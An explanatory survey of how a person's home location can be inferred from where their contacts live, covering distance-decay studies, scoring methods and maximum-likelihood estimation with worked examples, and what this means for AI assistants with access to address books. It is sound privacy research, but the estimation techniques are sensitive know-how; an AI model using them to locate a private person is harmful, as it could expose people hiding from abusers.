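# Locating people through their contacts, and what this means for AI assistants that can see social graphs

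## How contacts can reveal where someone lives

People tend to know others who live near them, so anyone who learns where a person's friends live can often make a fair guess at where that person lives. For example, a hypothetical user, Marta, leaves the location field of her social network profile blank. Of her fourteen contacts, eight publicly list their home as the small town of Elmstead, two list other cities, and four list nothing. An observer's best guess would be that Marta lives in Elmstead. This might well be right, but the eight could also be old schoolmates from a town she left ten years ago.

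A *social graph* is a record of connections between people, such as friendships, follows, saved contacts or exchanged messages. Each connection is a *tie*. Marta's *ego network* consists of her contacts and whatever ties among them the observer can see. Definitions differ on whether to include the ties among contacts. *Preferentiality and bandwidth drive tie activity in online and offline ego networks* (2026) counts only the ties between a person and her contacts, while the general sociological definition in *Structure of Ego-alter relationships of Politicians in Twitter* (2022) includes both kinds. The difference matters in practice because a phone's address book shows whom its owner knows but seldom whether those people know each other, whereas a social network often shows both.

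Marta is a *non-disclosing user*, meaning that she has not given her location to the observer, the party trying to infer it. Ten of her fourteen contacts are *located contacts*, meaning that the observer already knows where they live or can read it from other data. Both terms depend on the observer. Marta's bank has her address, so she is not a non-disclosing user to the bank. A friend who shows a home town only to friends is a located contact for some observers but not for others.

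The guess about Elmstead relies on *geographic homophily*, the tendency of connected people to live closer together than people paired at random. Sociologists use "homophily" to mean people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. In a review of the research, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) wrote that "perhaps the most basic source of homophily is space", since contact with people far away takes more effort. The chance that two people know each other falls as the distance between them grows, a pattern called *distance decay*, and researchers have measured how quickly it falls.

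### Home, whereabouts, and the difference between inferring and reading

A *home location* is where a person lives, as distinct from where they are at a given moment. Zheng, Han and Sun (2017), in *A Survey of Location Prediction on Twitter*, distinguish a user's long-term home from the place where the user sent a particular post and from places the post mentions. If Marta spends a week in Lisbon, her eight contacts in Elmstead still suggest that she lives in Elmstead. A friend could reveal that she is in Lisbon by posting a restaurant photo and tagging her. Humbert and Huguenin, in the encyclopedia entry *Interdependent Privacy (IDP)*, list such tags, along with photos and IP addresses, as sources of co-location information, meaning evidence that two people were in the same place.

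The home that researchers infer from someone's data can depend on the rule they use. Bojic, Massaro and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing the right home location definition method for the given dataset*, compared five common rules for picking a home out of someone's geotagged photos or card payments. Three of the rules choose the place with the most records, the most active days, or the longest span between first and last record. The other two choose the place with the most records or the most active days, counting only the hours from 7 PM to 7 AM. Different rules could easily pick different homes for a student with a rented room and a bedroom at her parents' house. When researchers treat one of these homes as the truth and score a prediction against it, part of the measured error comes from the rule.

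Inferring a location also differs from reading it. If Marta writes to a friend that the parcel should go to 14 Mill Lane, anyone with access to the message can learn her address without looking at her contacts. A GPS record or the address field of a contact card can be read in much the same way. An observer who has no such record has to infer where she lives.

An *AI assistant* is a language-model system that answers or acts for a user and may read the user's messages, contacts or accounts. The distinction is easy to miss with an assistant because one mailbox can hold both kinds of material. An assistant that repeats Mill Lane to the wrong person has leaked a stored fact. That leak is serious, but it isn't evidence that the assistant could have worked out the town from Marta's friends. Deleting every address from the mailbox also doesn't stop someone from counting where the correspondents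 live.

### How researchers score a guess

Researchers usually run a *held-out test*, in which they hide the known locations of some people, predict them from the remaining data, and compare the results. The basic measure is *error distance*, the distance between the predicted and true locations. If five predictions miss by 2, 5, 8, 40 and 3,000 kilometres, the median error is 8 km and the mean is 611 km. The method will seem much more accurate to a reader who sees only the median than to one who sees only the mean.

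A second measure is the share of predictions that fall within a given radius. In the same example, three of five land within 10 km and four of five within 161 km (100 miles), the threshold that Zheng and colleagues say is commonly used. That threshold is generous. Mourad, Scholer and colleagues (2019), in *A Practical Guide for the Effective Evaluation of Twitter User Geolocation*, point out that neighbouring cities in a widely used world gazetteer are on average 32 to 46 miles apart, so a prediction two cities away from the truth can count as a success. This may be accurate enough for a company choosing which regional advertisements to show. If someone is hiding from a former partner, a prediction within 161 km reveals their region but not their street, and usually not their town.

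Some methods give no prediction for some people, and a method's *coverage* is the share of people for whom it gives one. *User's Centrality Analysis for Home Location Estimation* (2019) considers a simple rule that assigns each user the most frequent home among their friends. It sorts users into those the rule places correctly, those it places wrongly, and those it cannot place because their friends offer no clue. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, uses a similar rule for some accounts. It assigns no location to users without locatable friends and flags them as possible bots, which would include a private person whose friends are equally private.

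Leaving out a method's coverage can make the method look far stronger than it is. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 people, 300 live in the country's largest city.

| Way of guessing | People given a prediction | Correct | Correct among predictions | Coverage | Correct among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict only when many located contacts agree | 100 | 90 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Predict whenever there is one located contact | 800 | 480 | 60% | 80% | 48% |
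| Always name the largest city | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 100% | 30% |

Zheng and colleagues call the fourth column precision and the last one recall, which is precision multiplied by coverage. The cautious method has the highest precision but finds the fewest homes. A regulator asking how many people a practice exposes should look at recall. A person who knows that most of her contacts openly list the same town has more reason to worry about precision, since she is likely to be among the hundred.

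The bottom row is a *baseline*, a crude guess that any serious method should beat, and it has to cover the same people as the method being tested. Suppose 85 of the 100 people in the top row live in the largest city. Guessing that city for everyone would have been right 85 times, so the contacts added five of the 90 correct answers. Mourad and colleagues recommend comparing methods with a baseline and using several measures, because the choice of measure can change which method performs best. They also recommend averaging over places as well as over people. If a method correctly places 90 of 100 city dwellers and none of 10 villagers, it is right for 82% of people, but the average of the two places' success rates is only 45%.

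Jurgens, Finnethy and colleagues (2015), in *Geolocation Prediction in Twitter Using Social Networks*, use a different baseline, which gives each user the location of one randomly chosen located contact. The baseline uses the social graph but doesn't weigh or combine contacts, so any improvement over it must come from how a method does so. They run the procedure for four rounds, and after the first round, newly placed users can serve as located contacts for others. Reusing inferred locations this way is called *label propagation*. It lets the procedure locate more users, but it also lets early mistakes spread.

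### Four observers

Who can make the guess, and about whom, depends on which part of the graph the observer holds.

The company that runs a social network can usually see more than anyone else, including every tie on its platform, even those among a user's contacts, and every location its members have entered. It can use this information to try to locate members who left the field blank. If members also upload their phone contacts, it can try to locate people who never joined. Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, use the term *shadow profile* for information about a person assembled from what others disclose. The profile is partial when it fills in what a member chose not to share, and full when it describes someone with no account. They studied what a network could infer about sexual orientation, and offered no evidence that any company kept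 such profiles.

An app or assistant connected to one person's accounts holds a single ego network. If Marta links an assistant to her address book and mail, it can locate her more easily than anyone else because it sees her ties directly. It has less to go on for Tomas, one of her contacts, because it sees only his tie to Marta and whatever group chats and copied-in emails reveal about his other acquaintances. If his contact card includes a street address, though, the assistant doesn't need to infer where he lives. It learns about strangers only when someone's message mentions them. Existing assistants may not open all of this material.

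The operator of such a service can learn more if it can combine the data of many users. Say Tomas has never signed up, but forty users have him in their address books. One card pairs his name with a phone number, another pairs the number with an email address, and a third pairs the email address with a street. Salehzadeh Niksirat, Velykoivanenko and colleagues explain in *Addressing the Address Books' (Interdependent) Privacy Issues* that a provider can link and merge profiles in this way when cards hold several unique identifiers. They count any provider that can read the cards as a possible adversary, including third-party apps to which users have granted access. Even if no card contains his address, the operator may know where many of the forty users live and could use that to estimate where he lives. The people most exposed are then those like Tomas, who never agreed to anything. All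 of this depends on the operator pooling the data, so a company that keeps each customer's data separate or cannot decrypt it does not have one large graph, even with a million customers.

Finally, an outsider can read public friend and follower lists. Gong and Liu (2016), in *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*, name criminals, advertisers, data brokers and surveillance agencies among those with a motive, and assume that they collect only public data. Marta can hide her own list of friends and still appear on her friends' lists, because a tie is visible if either side makes it public. The outsider's target is typically a stranger. An assistant that can browse the web may put its user in the outsider's position, which is a different risk from those created by access to the user's own address book.

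Humbert and Huguenin note that most works on this kind of privacy are about protecting individuals from each other, and only a few treat service providers as the adversary. Three of the four observers just described are service providers.

### Interdependent privacy

Marta's problem is an example of *interdependent privacy*, in which one person's actions or data affect another person's privacy. Humbert and Huguenin credit Biczók and Chia with introducing the term in 2013. They trace the problem to data that directly features several people, such as a group photo, and to data about one person that is correlated with facts about others.

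Marta's case is harder to handle because it is of the correlated kind. Each of the eight contacts disclosed only their own town. None of them mentioned her, and it would be strange to say that they needed her permission. The exposure comes from combining the eight disclosures with her ties to those contacts. An uploaded address book is a simpler case because it contains other people's details, so one can at least ask whether the uploader should have shared them.

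Barocas and Levy (2020), in *Privacy Dependencies*, use somewhat different categories. In a tie-based dependency, an observer learns about someone through her relationships. In a similarity-based one, the observer infers an unknown attribute from people who resemble her and whose attribute is known. They add a third kind, based on how people differ. Inferring location from contacts arguably needs both of the first two. Marta's ties determine whose towns to look at, and the observer then assumes she is similar enough to those people to live where they do. The inference fails if either part does, which is one reason to expect it to work unevenly.

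*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, separates the *primary subject* of a piece of data from its *secondary subjects*, other people whom the same data exposes and who may not know about it. A contact list passed from one service to another has many secondary subjects. These terms work well when the data contains the people it exposes, but less well for Marta, who appears in none of the eight profiles. A safeguard that only checks whether a text includes details about third parties would let all eight through.

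### What each kind of evidence can establish

Measurements of friendship and distance can show that social ties carry information about location, and how quickly that information decreases with distance. Estimating where a particular person is also requires a statistical model, which applies the general pattern to that person's ties and assumes they follow it.

Held-out tests measure error only for people whose location the researchers already know. The people of most interest keep theirs private, and they may well differ in whom they know and in how many of their ties are visible. Jurgens and colleagues raise a related objection to tests on networks containing only users with known locations. Such users are a small and unrepresentative part of the real platform, where a typical person has far fewer contacts with known locations.

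A platform's own records can't be used to check guesses about people who never joined. Researchers can get around this in simulations by treating some members as non-members. Sarigol and colleagues, for example, used the order in which people joined the social network Friendster to decide who counted as a member. However, the people treated as non-members did eventually join, and people who never join may have different kinds of friends.

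Experiments with language models test what a model does with material the experimenter supplies. Hussain and colleagues' scenarios test whether a model recognises that data concerns several people, who they are, and whether sharing it would be appropriate. A model's performance on these scenarios doesn't show whether it could name Elmstead. Observing assistants in use shows which data they can open, keep and combine, and therefore which of the four observers their operators resemble. It yields no error distance, so any claim about how precisely an assistant could locate someone has to rely on figures from the tests on social networks.

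## Measurements of friendship and distance

*Spatial properties of online social services* (Scellato, 2012) traces evidence of distance decay back to 1941, when Stewart found that college students were less likely to be friends the farther apart they were. Later researchers saw the same pattern in new housing developments and in residences for the elderly. New technology has repeatedly led people to predict that distance would stop mattering. In 1894, half a century after the first telegraph line, Cooley wrote that distance as an obstacle to communication was "hardly worth considering", and in the 1990s Frances Cairncross published *The Death of Distance*. Online networks later let researchers test the prediction on millions of people.

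An early large test used LiveJournal, a blogging site whose members list their home town and their friends. In *Geographic Routing in Social Networks*, Liben-Nowell, Novak and colleagues (2005) studied the 495,836 members whose US home towns they could map, and the almost four million friendships among them. For each distance, they divided the number of friendships by the number of pairs of members living that far apart. This probability of friendship fell with distance up to about 1,000 km, then levelled off at about five in a million.

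Liben-Nowell and colleagues attribute this floor to friendships that have nothing to do with geography, such as those between people who met online through a shared interest. Five in a million, multiplied by 495,836 members, gives about 2.5 such friends per person. The average member had eight friends, so geography accounts for the other 5.5, or 69%. The calculation doesn't show which friendships belong to which group. The 69% also comes from a site where people went to read strangers' diaries, and the share may well be different in a phone's address book.

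### The curve for Facebook

Backstrom, Sun and Marlow (2010), in *Find Me If You Can*, could measure much shorter distances because they worked at Facebook and had street addresses. About 6% of the roughly 100 million US users had entered one, and the researchers could convert about 60% of these into coordinates. That left 3.5 million people, of whom 2.9 million had at least one friend in the same group, with 30.6 million ties among them. After computing the distance between every possible pair, they fitted this curve to the probability of friendship, with *d* in miles:

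p(d) = 0.0019 × (d + 0.196)^−1.05

The exponent, −1.05, sets how fast the probability falls with distance. Beyond the first mile or so, doubling the distance roughly halves the chance that two people are friends. The factor 0.0019 sets the overall level. By this formula, two users at the same spot have about a 1 in 95 chance of being friends. The chance falls to about 1 in 640 at one mile, 1 in 6,000 at ten miles and 1 in 66,000 at a hundred.

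The remaining number, 0.196 miles or about 315 metres, flattens the curve at short range. Without it, the probability would double with every halving of the distance and become infinite at zero. Adding 0.196 changes almost nothing when *d* is large, so moving from 20 miles to 10 still doubles the probability. The constant has more effect at short distances, where moving from 0.2 miles to 0.1 raises the probability by only about 36%.

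The likely reason is that a short walk takes little effort, so whether neighbours become friends depends on other things. *The anatomy of urban social networks*, a study of mobile phone users, similarly assumes that social differences limit ties across a whole city more than distance does. Some of the flattening could also come from small errors in converting addresses to coordinates. Either way, a tie helps an observer choose between two towns much more than between two neighbouring streets.

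### Population density and rank

A single curve for the whole country hides a large difference between city and countryside. Backstrom and colleagues give the example of someone who knows five people within a mile. If 10,000 people live within that mile, the chance of knowing any one of them is 0.0005. If only 1,000 do, the chance is 0.005, ten times as high.

Backstrom and colleagues split their users into three equal groups by the population density where they lived. At a distance of a few miles, people in sparse areas were the most likely to know a given person. The three groups were equally likely to at about 50 miles, and beyond that the order reversed, with city dwellers more likely to. The researchers suggest that people in cities travel more and move between cities more often. A contact a few miles away is therefore better evidence of a person's location in the countryside than in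 a city.

Liben-Nowell and colleagues had already proposed correcting for density by replacing distance with *rank*. A contact's rank is the number of people who live closer to a person than that contact does. Suppose that Ines lives two kilometres from Marta. In a village, 300 people might live closer to Marta than Ines does, so Ines has rank 300. In a large city, the same two kilometres might give her rank 40,000. Under the rank model, the probability of friendship is inversely proportional to rank, so Ines is far more likely to be Marta's friend in the village.

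Liben-Nowell and colleagues proposed it to explain a puzzle about how messages travel. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, people passed a message to a stranger through a short chain of acquaintances. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg had proved that, in an evenly spread population on a flat surface, people can find such chains only if the probability of a tie is inversely proportional to the square of distance. On LiveJournal, it was roughly inversely proportional to distance itself. Yet when Liben-Nowell and colleagues simulated messages that always went to the friend closest to the target, 13% reached the target's city, in just over four steps on average.

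The uneven spread of the population resolves the puzzle. If people lived evenly across a plane, the number within a given distance, and therefore rank, would grow with the square of that distance. One over rank would then fall with the square, as Kleinberg's proof requires. But people cluster in cities, and on LiveJournal rank grew roughly as distance to the power 0.8. One over rank therefore falls slightly more slowly than one over distance, much closer to what the researchers had measured. The curves for the US East and West Coasts, which had differed when plotted by distance, were also closer together when plotted by rank. The average member's city had 1,306 members, so the data can't show whether the rule also works within a city.

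Rank removes only part of the density effect. When Backstrom and colleagues plotted their three groups by rank, the curves overlapped more than before, but people in sparse areas still had more ties at low ranks, and city dwellers had more at high ranks. City dwellers' friends are therefore more scattered, even after allowing for how many people live nearby.

### Declared friends and people who talk

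A friend list can include people its owner hasn't spoken to in years, so the pattern might be weaker or stronger among people who are in touch. Leskovec and Horvitz (2014), in *Geospatial Structure of a Planetary-Scale Social Network*, studied 240 million users of Microsoft's instant messenger in June 2006. They counted a tie only if two people had exchanged at least one message that month, which gave 1.3 billion ties. Their earlier paper on the same data, *Planetary-Scale Views on an Instant-Messaging Network* (2008), reports that the number of ties falls rapidly with distance. Two people who had exchanged a message shared a ZIP code 23% of the time, compared with 0.1% for two users picked at random.

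Leskovec and Horvitz also simulated passing messages through the network. When each message went to the contact nearest the target, it had an 80% chance of coming within 10 km of the target in 11 steps, but it reached the target within 1,000 steps in only 2.5% of trials. They conclude that geography is a good guide to the right area but is little help in finding the person within it. However, their data were unlikely to show anything else, because they located users by internet address, which gives the right city, to within 25 miles, only about 83% of the time.

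Phone records allow a stricter definition of contact. *Geographical dispersal of mobile communication networks* (Lambiotte, Blondel and colleagues, 2008) used six months of calls and texts among 2.5 million customers of a Belgian operator, each located by billing postcode. It counted a tie between two people only if each had contacted the other at least six times. The probability of such a tie fell with the square of distance, much faster than on Facebook. Customers in Liège and Leuven mostly had ties on their own side of the country's language border, while those in Brussels had ties on both sides.

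Distance affects whether two people are friends much more than how much they communicate once they are. In *Far from the eyes, close on the Web*, Kaltenbrunner, Scellato and colleagues studied Tuenti, a Spanish social network, using the self-reported cities of 9.8 million users, more than 580 million friendships and three months of messages. About 60% of friendships joined people living within 10 km of each other, whereas only 10% of all possible pairs lived within 100 km. The probability of friendship was flat up to 30 km and then fell steeply. Among friends, the chance that one had posted a message to the other stayed between 15% and 35% at distances from zero to 1,000 km, and the average number of messages hardly changed.

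*Urban Gravity* (2009) also reports that fewer distant pairs of Belgian phone users are in contact, but those that are communicate about as intensely as nearby pairs. On Microsoft's messenger, distant pairs talked more often than nearby pairs, perhaps because instant messages replaced expensive long-distance calls.

An observer who can count messages therefore learns only a little more about location than one who sees just a friend list. Knowing which ties are active at all helps slightly. The average Tuenti friendship spanned 99 km, compared with 80 km for ties with at least one message. Backstrom and colleagues also found that weighting recent interaction more heavily slightly improved their location predictions. However, Marta's most frequent correspondent is not necessarily her nearest.

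### Does distance still matter?

Most of these figures are at least fifteen years old, and people have since changed how they work, meet and keep in touch. The best recent evidence comes from Facebook's Social Connectedness Index, which divides the number of friendships between two regions by the product of their numbers of users. *The Social Connectedness Index* (Johnston, Kuchler and colleagues, 2026) describes a release covering 178 countries and based on friendships in January 2026. In this release, a random user in Baden-Württemberg is about 38 times as likely to be friends with a random user in neighbouring Hesse as with one in the Azores.

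The index's new values have a correlation of 0.97 with those from 2021, both between countries and between US counties, so the pattern of connections between places has changed little in five years. The index can't be used to update the short-distance end of the 2010 curve, because it leaves out areas with fewer than 500 users and reports no distances between individuals.

*Unified framework for measuring segregation* (Happenhofer, Loomba and colleagues, 2026) used the index to compare models of friendship between US ZIP code areas. In all 40 states studied, models that count the people living in between, as rank does, fitted better than models using distance alone. The best-fitting model also accounted for race, education and income, and gave partial weight to people living slightly further away than the contact. Ties declined faster with distance in rural areas than in urban ones, which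 agrees with the 2010 Facebook result. They also seemed to decline faster in areas with lower incomes and less education. Happenhofer and colleagues advise caution about these group comparisons because they rest partly on areas chosen for their unusually uniform populations.

Two other recent papers support the general pattern. *Analysis of Proximity Informed User Behavior in a Global Online Social Network* (Breitmar, Harding and Zhang, 2024) found that proximity still made ties more likely, by an amount that varied between countries. *Connectivity and Community Structure of Online and Register-based Social Networks* (Menyhért, Bokányi and colleagues, 2024) compared Hyves, a Dutch social network with 6.2 million users, with government records of family, school and work ties among all 16.6 million residents of the Netherlands. Ties became less likely with distance in both, but the effect was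 weaker online. The data are from 2010, so they don't show whether the pattern has lasted.

| Data | Where researchers placed people | What counts as a tie | Exponent | Probability of a tie at ten times the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveJournal | Home town | Listed friend | −1.2, after subtracting the background | About 1/16 |
| Facebook, US | Street address | Friend | −1.05 | About 1/11 |
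| Belgian phones | Billing postcode | Repeated two-way contact | −2 | 1/100 |
| Tuenti | City | Friend | −1.8, after subtracting the background | About 1/60 |
| Hyves | Municipality | Friend | −0.77 | About 1/6 |
| Dutch records | Municipality | Family, school or work | −1.11 | About 1/13 |

The last column follows from the exponent and applies only beyond the flat, short-range part of the curve. Every study found a decline with distance, but the rates differ widely. *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) likewise reports that distance clearly reduces phone communication, but by no single rule. The differences probably reflect how each study defined a tie, how precisely it located people, and how each country's population is spread out. Applying the Facebook curve to Belgian phone contacts will overestimate how many of them are far away.

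### Why friends live near each other

The most obvious reason friends tend to live close together is that people meet those who are nearby, which Scellato connects with Zipf's "Principle of Least Effort". Much of this meeting happens in local places. Menyhért and colleagues found that family, school and work ties combined matched the pattern of Hyves friendships between municipalities better than any one of the three alone.

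Proximity also helps people stay in touch. Breitmar and colleagues found that distance had a stronger effect where two people could meet in person. Lambiotte and colleagues found that the average phone call lengthened with distance up to about 40 km, then stayed at about four minutes. Their explanation is that people who live close together call to arrange a meeting, while people further apart call to talk. This is consistent with friendships surviving at a distance as long as one of the friends keeps calling.

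Friendships can also affect where people live. Happenhofer and colleagues cite longitudinal evidence that people who move house tend to choose neighbourhoods where they already have more contacts.

Moving away has the opposite effect, because people take old ties with them. Lambiotte and colleagues modeled this simply. At each step, a randomly chosen person moves with probability *p* and keeps all their ties. Otherwise, they stay, drop their old ties and befriend the people around them. In the long run, the share of ties between people in the same place is (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*), which is 82% if one step in ten is a move and a third if half are. Real people don't drop all their old friends at once, but the model shows how a population can have mostly local ties and still include many people whose contacts live somewhere else.

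An observer can guess where Marta lives without knowing which of these causes produced her ties. She may have met her eight Elmstead contacts at the local school, or she may have moved to Elmstead because they were there. Either history makes it more likely that she lives near them, and the guess relies only on that association. The cause matters more for predicting change. If proximity led to friendship only because people met at an office, for example, a shift to remote work should gradually weaken the pattern. Happenhofer and colleagues note that data from a single point in time can't separate the causes.

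### What disclosing users cannot show

The LiveJournal, Facebook and Tuenti measurements all rely on locations that users chose to give. Those users are not a random sample, which can distort the curve. Leaving people out at random would not, since it would remove friendships and possible pairs in the same proportion. Backstrom and colleagues found that 58% of the users with a usable address were men, compared with 45% of all US users. Users with a usable address also had a median of 105 friends, compared with 47 for all US users. The factor 0.0019 is therefore probably too high for a typical user, and it is impossible to tell from the data whether the exponent is wrong as well.

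Another problem is that the Facebook curve uses only friendships in which both people gave an address. A guess about a user who gave no address relies on their friendships with people who did, and the researchers could not measure how far apart any of those friends lived.

Other sources don't depend on people's willingness to publish where they live. The Belgian operator had billing postcodes, Microsoft had internet addresses, and the Dutch records cover everyone. Distance decay appears in all three, so it isn't limited to people who choose to share their location. Each source still has gaps. The Belgian study dropped about 800,000 customers with incomplete profiles, and the Dutch records don't show whether two cousins ever speak. The Social Connectedness Index also includes users who never stated a location, but Facebook estimates where they live with a proprietary model. If that model uses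 friends' locations, the index would partly reflect the assumption that friends live near each other, and outsiders can't check whether it does.

None of these studies reports a separate curve for people who keep their location private. Someone who hides her address after leaving a violent partner may have most of her contacts in the town she left. If such people are a small minority, a curve for the whole population would look almost the same with or without them.

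## A model for estimating location from contacts

Backstrom and colleagues use their Facebook friendship curve to estimate where someone lives. They take the person's ties as given and look for the home location that would make those ties most probable, called the *maximum-likelihood estimate*.

### Multiplying the tie probabilities

Suppose a user named Nadia has five contacts with known locations: three in city A, one in city B and one in city C. City A is 200 miles from B and 1,000 miles from C, and B is 900 miles from C. For simplicity, any contact in Nadia's own city lives 5 miles from her.

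If Nadia lives in A, three of her ties span 5 miles, one spans 200 and one spans 1,000. Under the Facebook curve, p(d) = 0.0019 × (d + 0.196)^−1.05, the probability of a tie is about 1 in 3,000 at 5 miles, 1 in 137,000 at 200 miles, 1 in 666,000 at 900 miles and 1 in 744,000 at 1,000 miles. Multiplying the five probabilities gives the likelihood of the ties if she lives in A. The same calculation for the other cities uses different distances.

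| Nadia's home | Miles to the three contacts in A | Miles to the contact in B | Miles to the contact in C | Likelihood of the ties, compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 each | 200 | 1,000 | 1 |
| B | 200 each | 5 | 900 | 1/1,915 |
| C | 1,000 each | 900 | 5 | about 1/300,000 |

A tie is about 46 times as likely at 5 miles as at 200. Each contact in A therefore favours A over B by 46 to 1, and the contact in B favours B by the same amount. A has two more contacts than B, so the odds favour A by 46 × 46, or about 2,100 to 1. B is 100 miles closer to C than A is, so the contact in C lowers these odds slightly, to about 1,900 to 1.

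If Nadia had only one contact in each city, the contacts in A and B would cancel out, and the contact in C would favor B over A by only 1.12 to 1. If the three cities were the only candidates and equally likely at the start, B would have a 48% chance, A 43% and C 9%.

### Counting the people she doesn't know

The full likelihood also includes everyone who is not a contact. If the curve gives probability p for a tie between Nadia and some stranger, the probability of no tie is 1 − p. For a home at x, the full likelihood is

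L(x) = (product of p over her contacts) × (product of 1 − p over everyone else)

where each p depends on the distance from x to that person. Because each p is tiny, the second product is close to e^−E, where E is the number of contacts the curve predicts for someone living at x. A place loses likelihood if Nadia ought to know many people there and doesn't.

If the curve predicts six located contacts for a resident of A and five for a resident of B, the second product favours B by a factor of e, or about 2.7. This raises B's lead to 3 to 1 when each city has one contact, but A still leads by 700 to 1 when it has three. Backstrom and colleagues therefore describe the term as mostly a tiebreaker. It could matter more between a village and a metropolis, since a gap of five predicted contacts changes the odds by a factor of about 150. A single curve also overstates how many neighbours a city dweller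 knows, so the term may penalise cities unfairly.

Evaluating the second product for every user and every place would take far too long. Backstrom and colleagues instead calculate one constant for each place, the product of 1 − p over all users, and correct it for the person's actual contacts by using p/(1 − p) in place of p. However, their rewritten formula leaves out the constant, as noted in *Analysis of Home Location Estimation with Iteration on Twitter Following Relationship* (Hironaka, Yoshida and Umemura, 2016). Without it, the formula hardly takes non-contacts into account.

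### Why averaging fails

Averaging the contacts' coordinates would be simpler, but Backstrom and colleagues point out that this would place someone in Nevada if they had ten friends in San Francisco and one in New York. On a flat map, the average of Nadia's five contacts is closer to B (170 miles) than to A (225 miles), although the tie terms make A about 90,000 times as likely as B.

The average is the point with the smallest total *squared* distance to the contacts, so one contact 1,000 miles away adds as much to that total as 10,000 contacts 10 miles away. But under the Facebook curve, a tie of 1,000 miles is only about 10% less probable than one of 900 miles, so moving the estimate towards a distant contact improves the fit very little.

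The curve rises so steeply near zero that the best estimate is usually exactly at a contact's home. Backstrom and colleagues prove this for people living along a straight road, ignoring non-contacts. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which a contact at v adds −1.05 × log(|x − v| + 0.196) to the score of a home at x, apart from a constant. The second derivative of this term is 1.05/(|x − v| + 0.196)², which is positive, so the total score is convex between two neighbouring contacts and highest at one of them. Beyond the last contact in either direction, moving farther out increases the distance to every contact and lowers the score, so the highest score must be at a contact's home.

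The proof doesn't extend to a two-dimensional map, and exceptions exist, but an exhaustive search by Backstrom and colleagues almost always found the maximum at a friend's location. Their method therefore tests only the contacts' addresses. The result marks the area around a contact, though it may look like a street address. If none of Nadia's located contacts lives in her town, the method can't identify that town.

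Another option is the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total unsquared distance to the contacts. *That's What Friends Are For* (Jurgens, 2013) uses it because distant contacts can't move it far if they make up less than half of the total. *The blind leading the blind* (Malmi, Solin and Gionis, 2015) shows that it is also a maximum-likelihood estimate for a curve that falls exponentially with distance. Such a curve makes long ties much rarer than the Facebook curve does.

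The two curves can give different answers. Suppose five contacts live along a road, two at mile 0 and one each at miles 100, 200 and 300. The geometric median is mile 100. The Facebook curve favours mile 0 over mile 100 by about 7 to 1, again counting local contacts as 5 miles away, because having two contacts nearby raises the likelihood more than the longer distances to the others lower it.

### Three contacts or one?

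Odds of 1,900 to 1 are far too extreme for someone with five contacts. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, given where Nadia lives, each tie arises independently of the others. But her three contacts in A might be classmates from a school there. If she has since moved to B, all three ties are misleading for the same reason.

If the three classmates count as one piece of evidence, Nadia effectively has one contact in each city, and B is slightly more likely. If they count as two, A is favored by about 41 to 1. The distance data can't show which count is right, so the same five contacts are compatible with anything from near certainty to roughly even odds.

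The same problem affects the *naive Bayes classifier*, a standard method that also multiplies probabilities as if they were independent. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) explains that adding a feature that duplicates an existing one gives that evidence extra weight and reduces the influence of the other features. It also notes that the classifier often performs well anyway. One likely reason is that picking the right option doesn't require the right odds, since 5 to 1 and 1,900 to 1 both select A. A model can therefore often choose the correct city even when the probability it assigns to that city is badly wrong.

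Contacts tend to come in groups. *Geographic Constraints on Social Network Groups* notes that geography has historically constrained the formation of groups based on friendship, kinship and work. *Egomunities, Exploring Socially Cohesive Person-based Communities* (2011) found 12 partly overlapping groups among one man's 145 Facebook friends, based on their ties to each other. One group was made up of friends in Brazil, and 18 friends belonged to no group. The friends clearly provide fewer than 145 independent pieces of evidence, though treating each group as a single piece would probably go too far.

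Some network models address this by giving each person an unobserved position in a "social space". *Latent Position Network Models* (2023) describes the original version, in which ties are independent only once these positions are known. Classmates could be close together in that space even if they now live far apart. *The Geometry of Continuous Latent Space Models for Network Data* (2017) interprets the positions as capturing the many unobserved social forces behind ties. *A Review of Latent Space Models for Social Networks* (2020) warns that versions based on distance may not suit highly clustered networks, and families and school classes are highly clustered.

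### Population, doubtful addresses and strong ties

Maximum likelihood treats every place as equally likely before considering the contacts. Malmi and colleagues instead multiply the likelihood by a *prior*, the probability of each place before the contacts are considered. Population is a natural basis for the prior. If A has ten times as many people as B, and Nadia has one contact in each city, the prior shifts the odds from 1.12 to 1 in favour of B to about 9 to 1 in favour of A. The prior favours large cities, while the term for non-contacts counts against them, so leaving out either one can bias the result.

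Counting contacts without correction creates a different bias. Jurgens found that choosing the most frequent place name among a person's contacts often picks a large city, because people tend to know several residents of large cities wherever they live. Jurgens and colleagues describe a correction by Rout and others, which considers how many friends a person has in a city relative to the number of Twitter users there.

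The contacts' listed locations may also be wrong or out of date. Malmi and colleagues handle this by averaging the tie probability over all the places where a contact might live. If each of Nadia's contacts listed in A and B has a 20% chance of living in the other city, a contact listed in A favours A by only 3.7 to 1 instead of 46 to 1. This ratio cannot exceed 4 to 1 (80% to 20%), however far apart the cities are. The overall odds for A fall from 1,900 to 1 to about 12 to 1.

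Some ties are also better evidence of location than others. Backstrom and colleagues tried adding an extra tie between people who had recently communicated or viewed each other's profiles, so that an active friend counted twice. In the example, this squares the friend's factor, raising it from 46 to about 2,100. In *Twitter User Geolocation Using a Unified Text and Network Prediction Model*, Rahimi, Cohn and Baldwin removed "celebrity" accounts, whose followers can live anywhere.

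Jurgens and colleagues describe two more complex methods. McGee, Caverlee and Cheng trained a model to predict the distance between two connected users and sorted each user's contacts into ten groups by how informative they were likely to be. Kong, Liu and Huang gave more weight to contacts who had many friends in common with the user. Shared friends may well indicate a close relationship, but they also suggest that the contacts belong to the same social group, so this weighting could make the independence problem worse.

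### Passing estimates along the network

Label propagation extends the estimate to people with no located contacts by treating the locations inferred in one round as known in the next. Locations known at the start stay fixed, but estimates can change in every round. The procedure stops when the estimates settle or after a set number of rounds.

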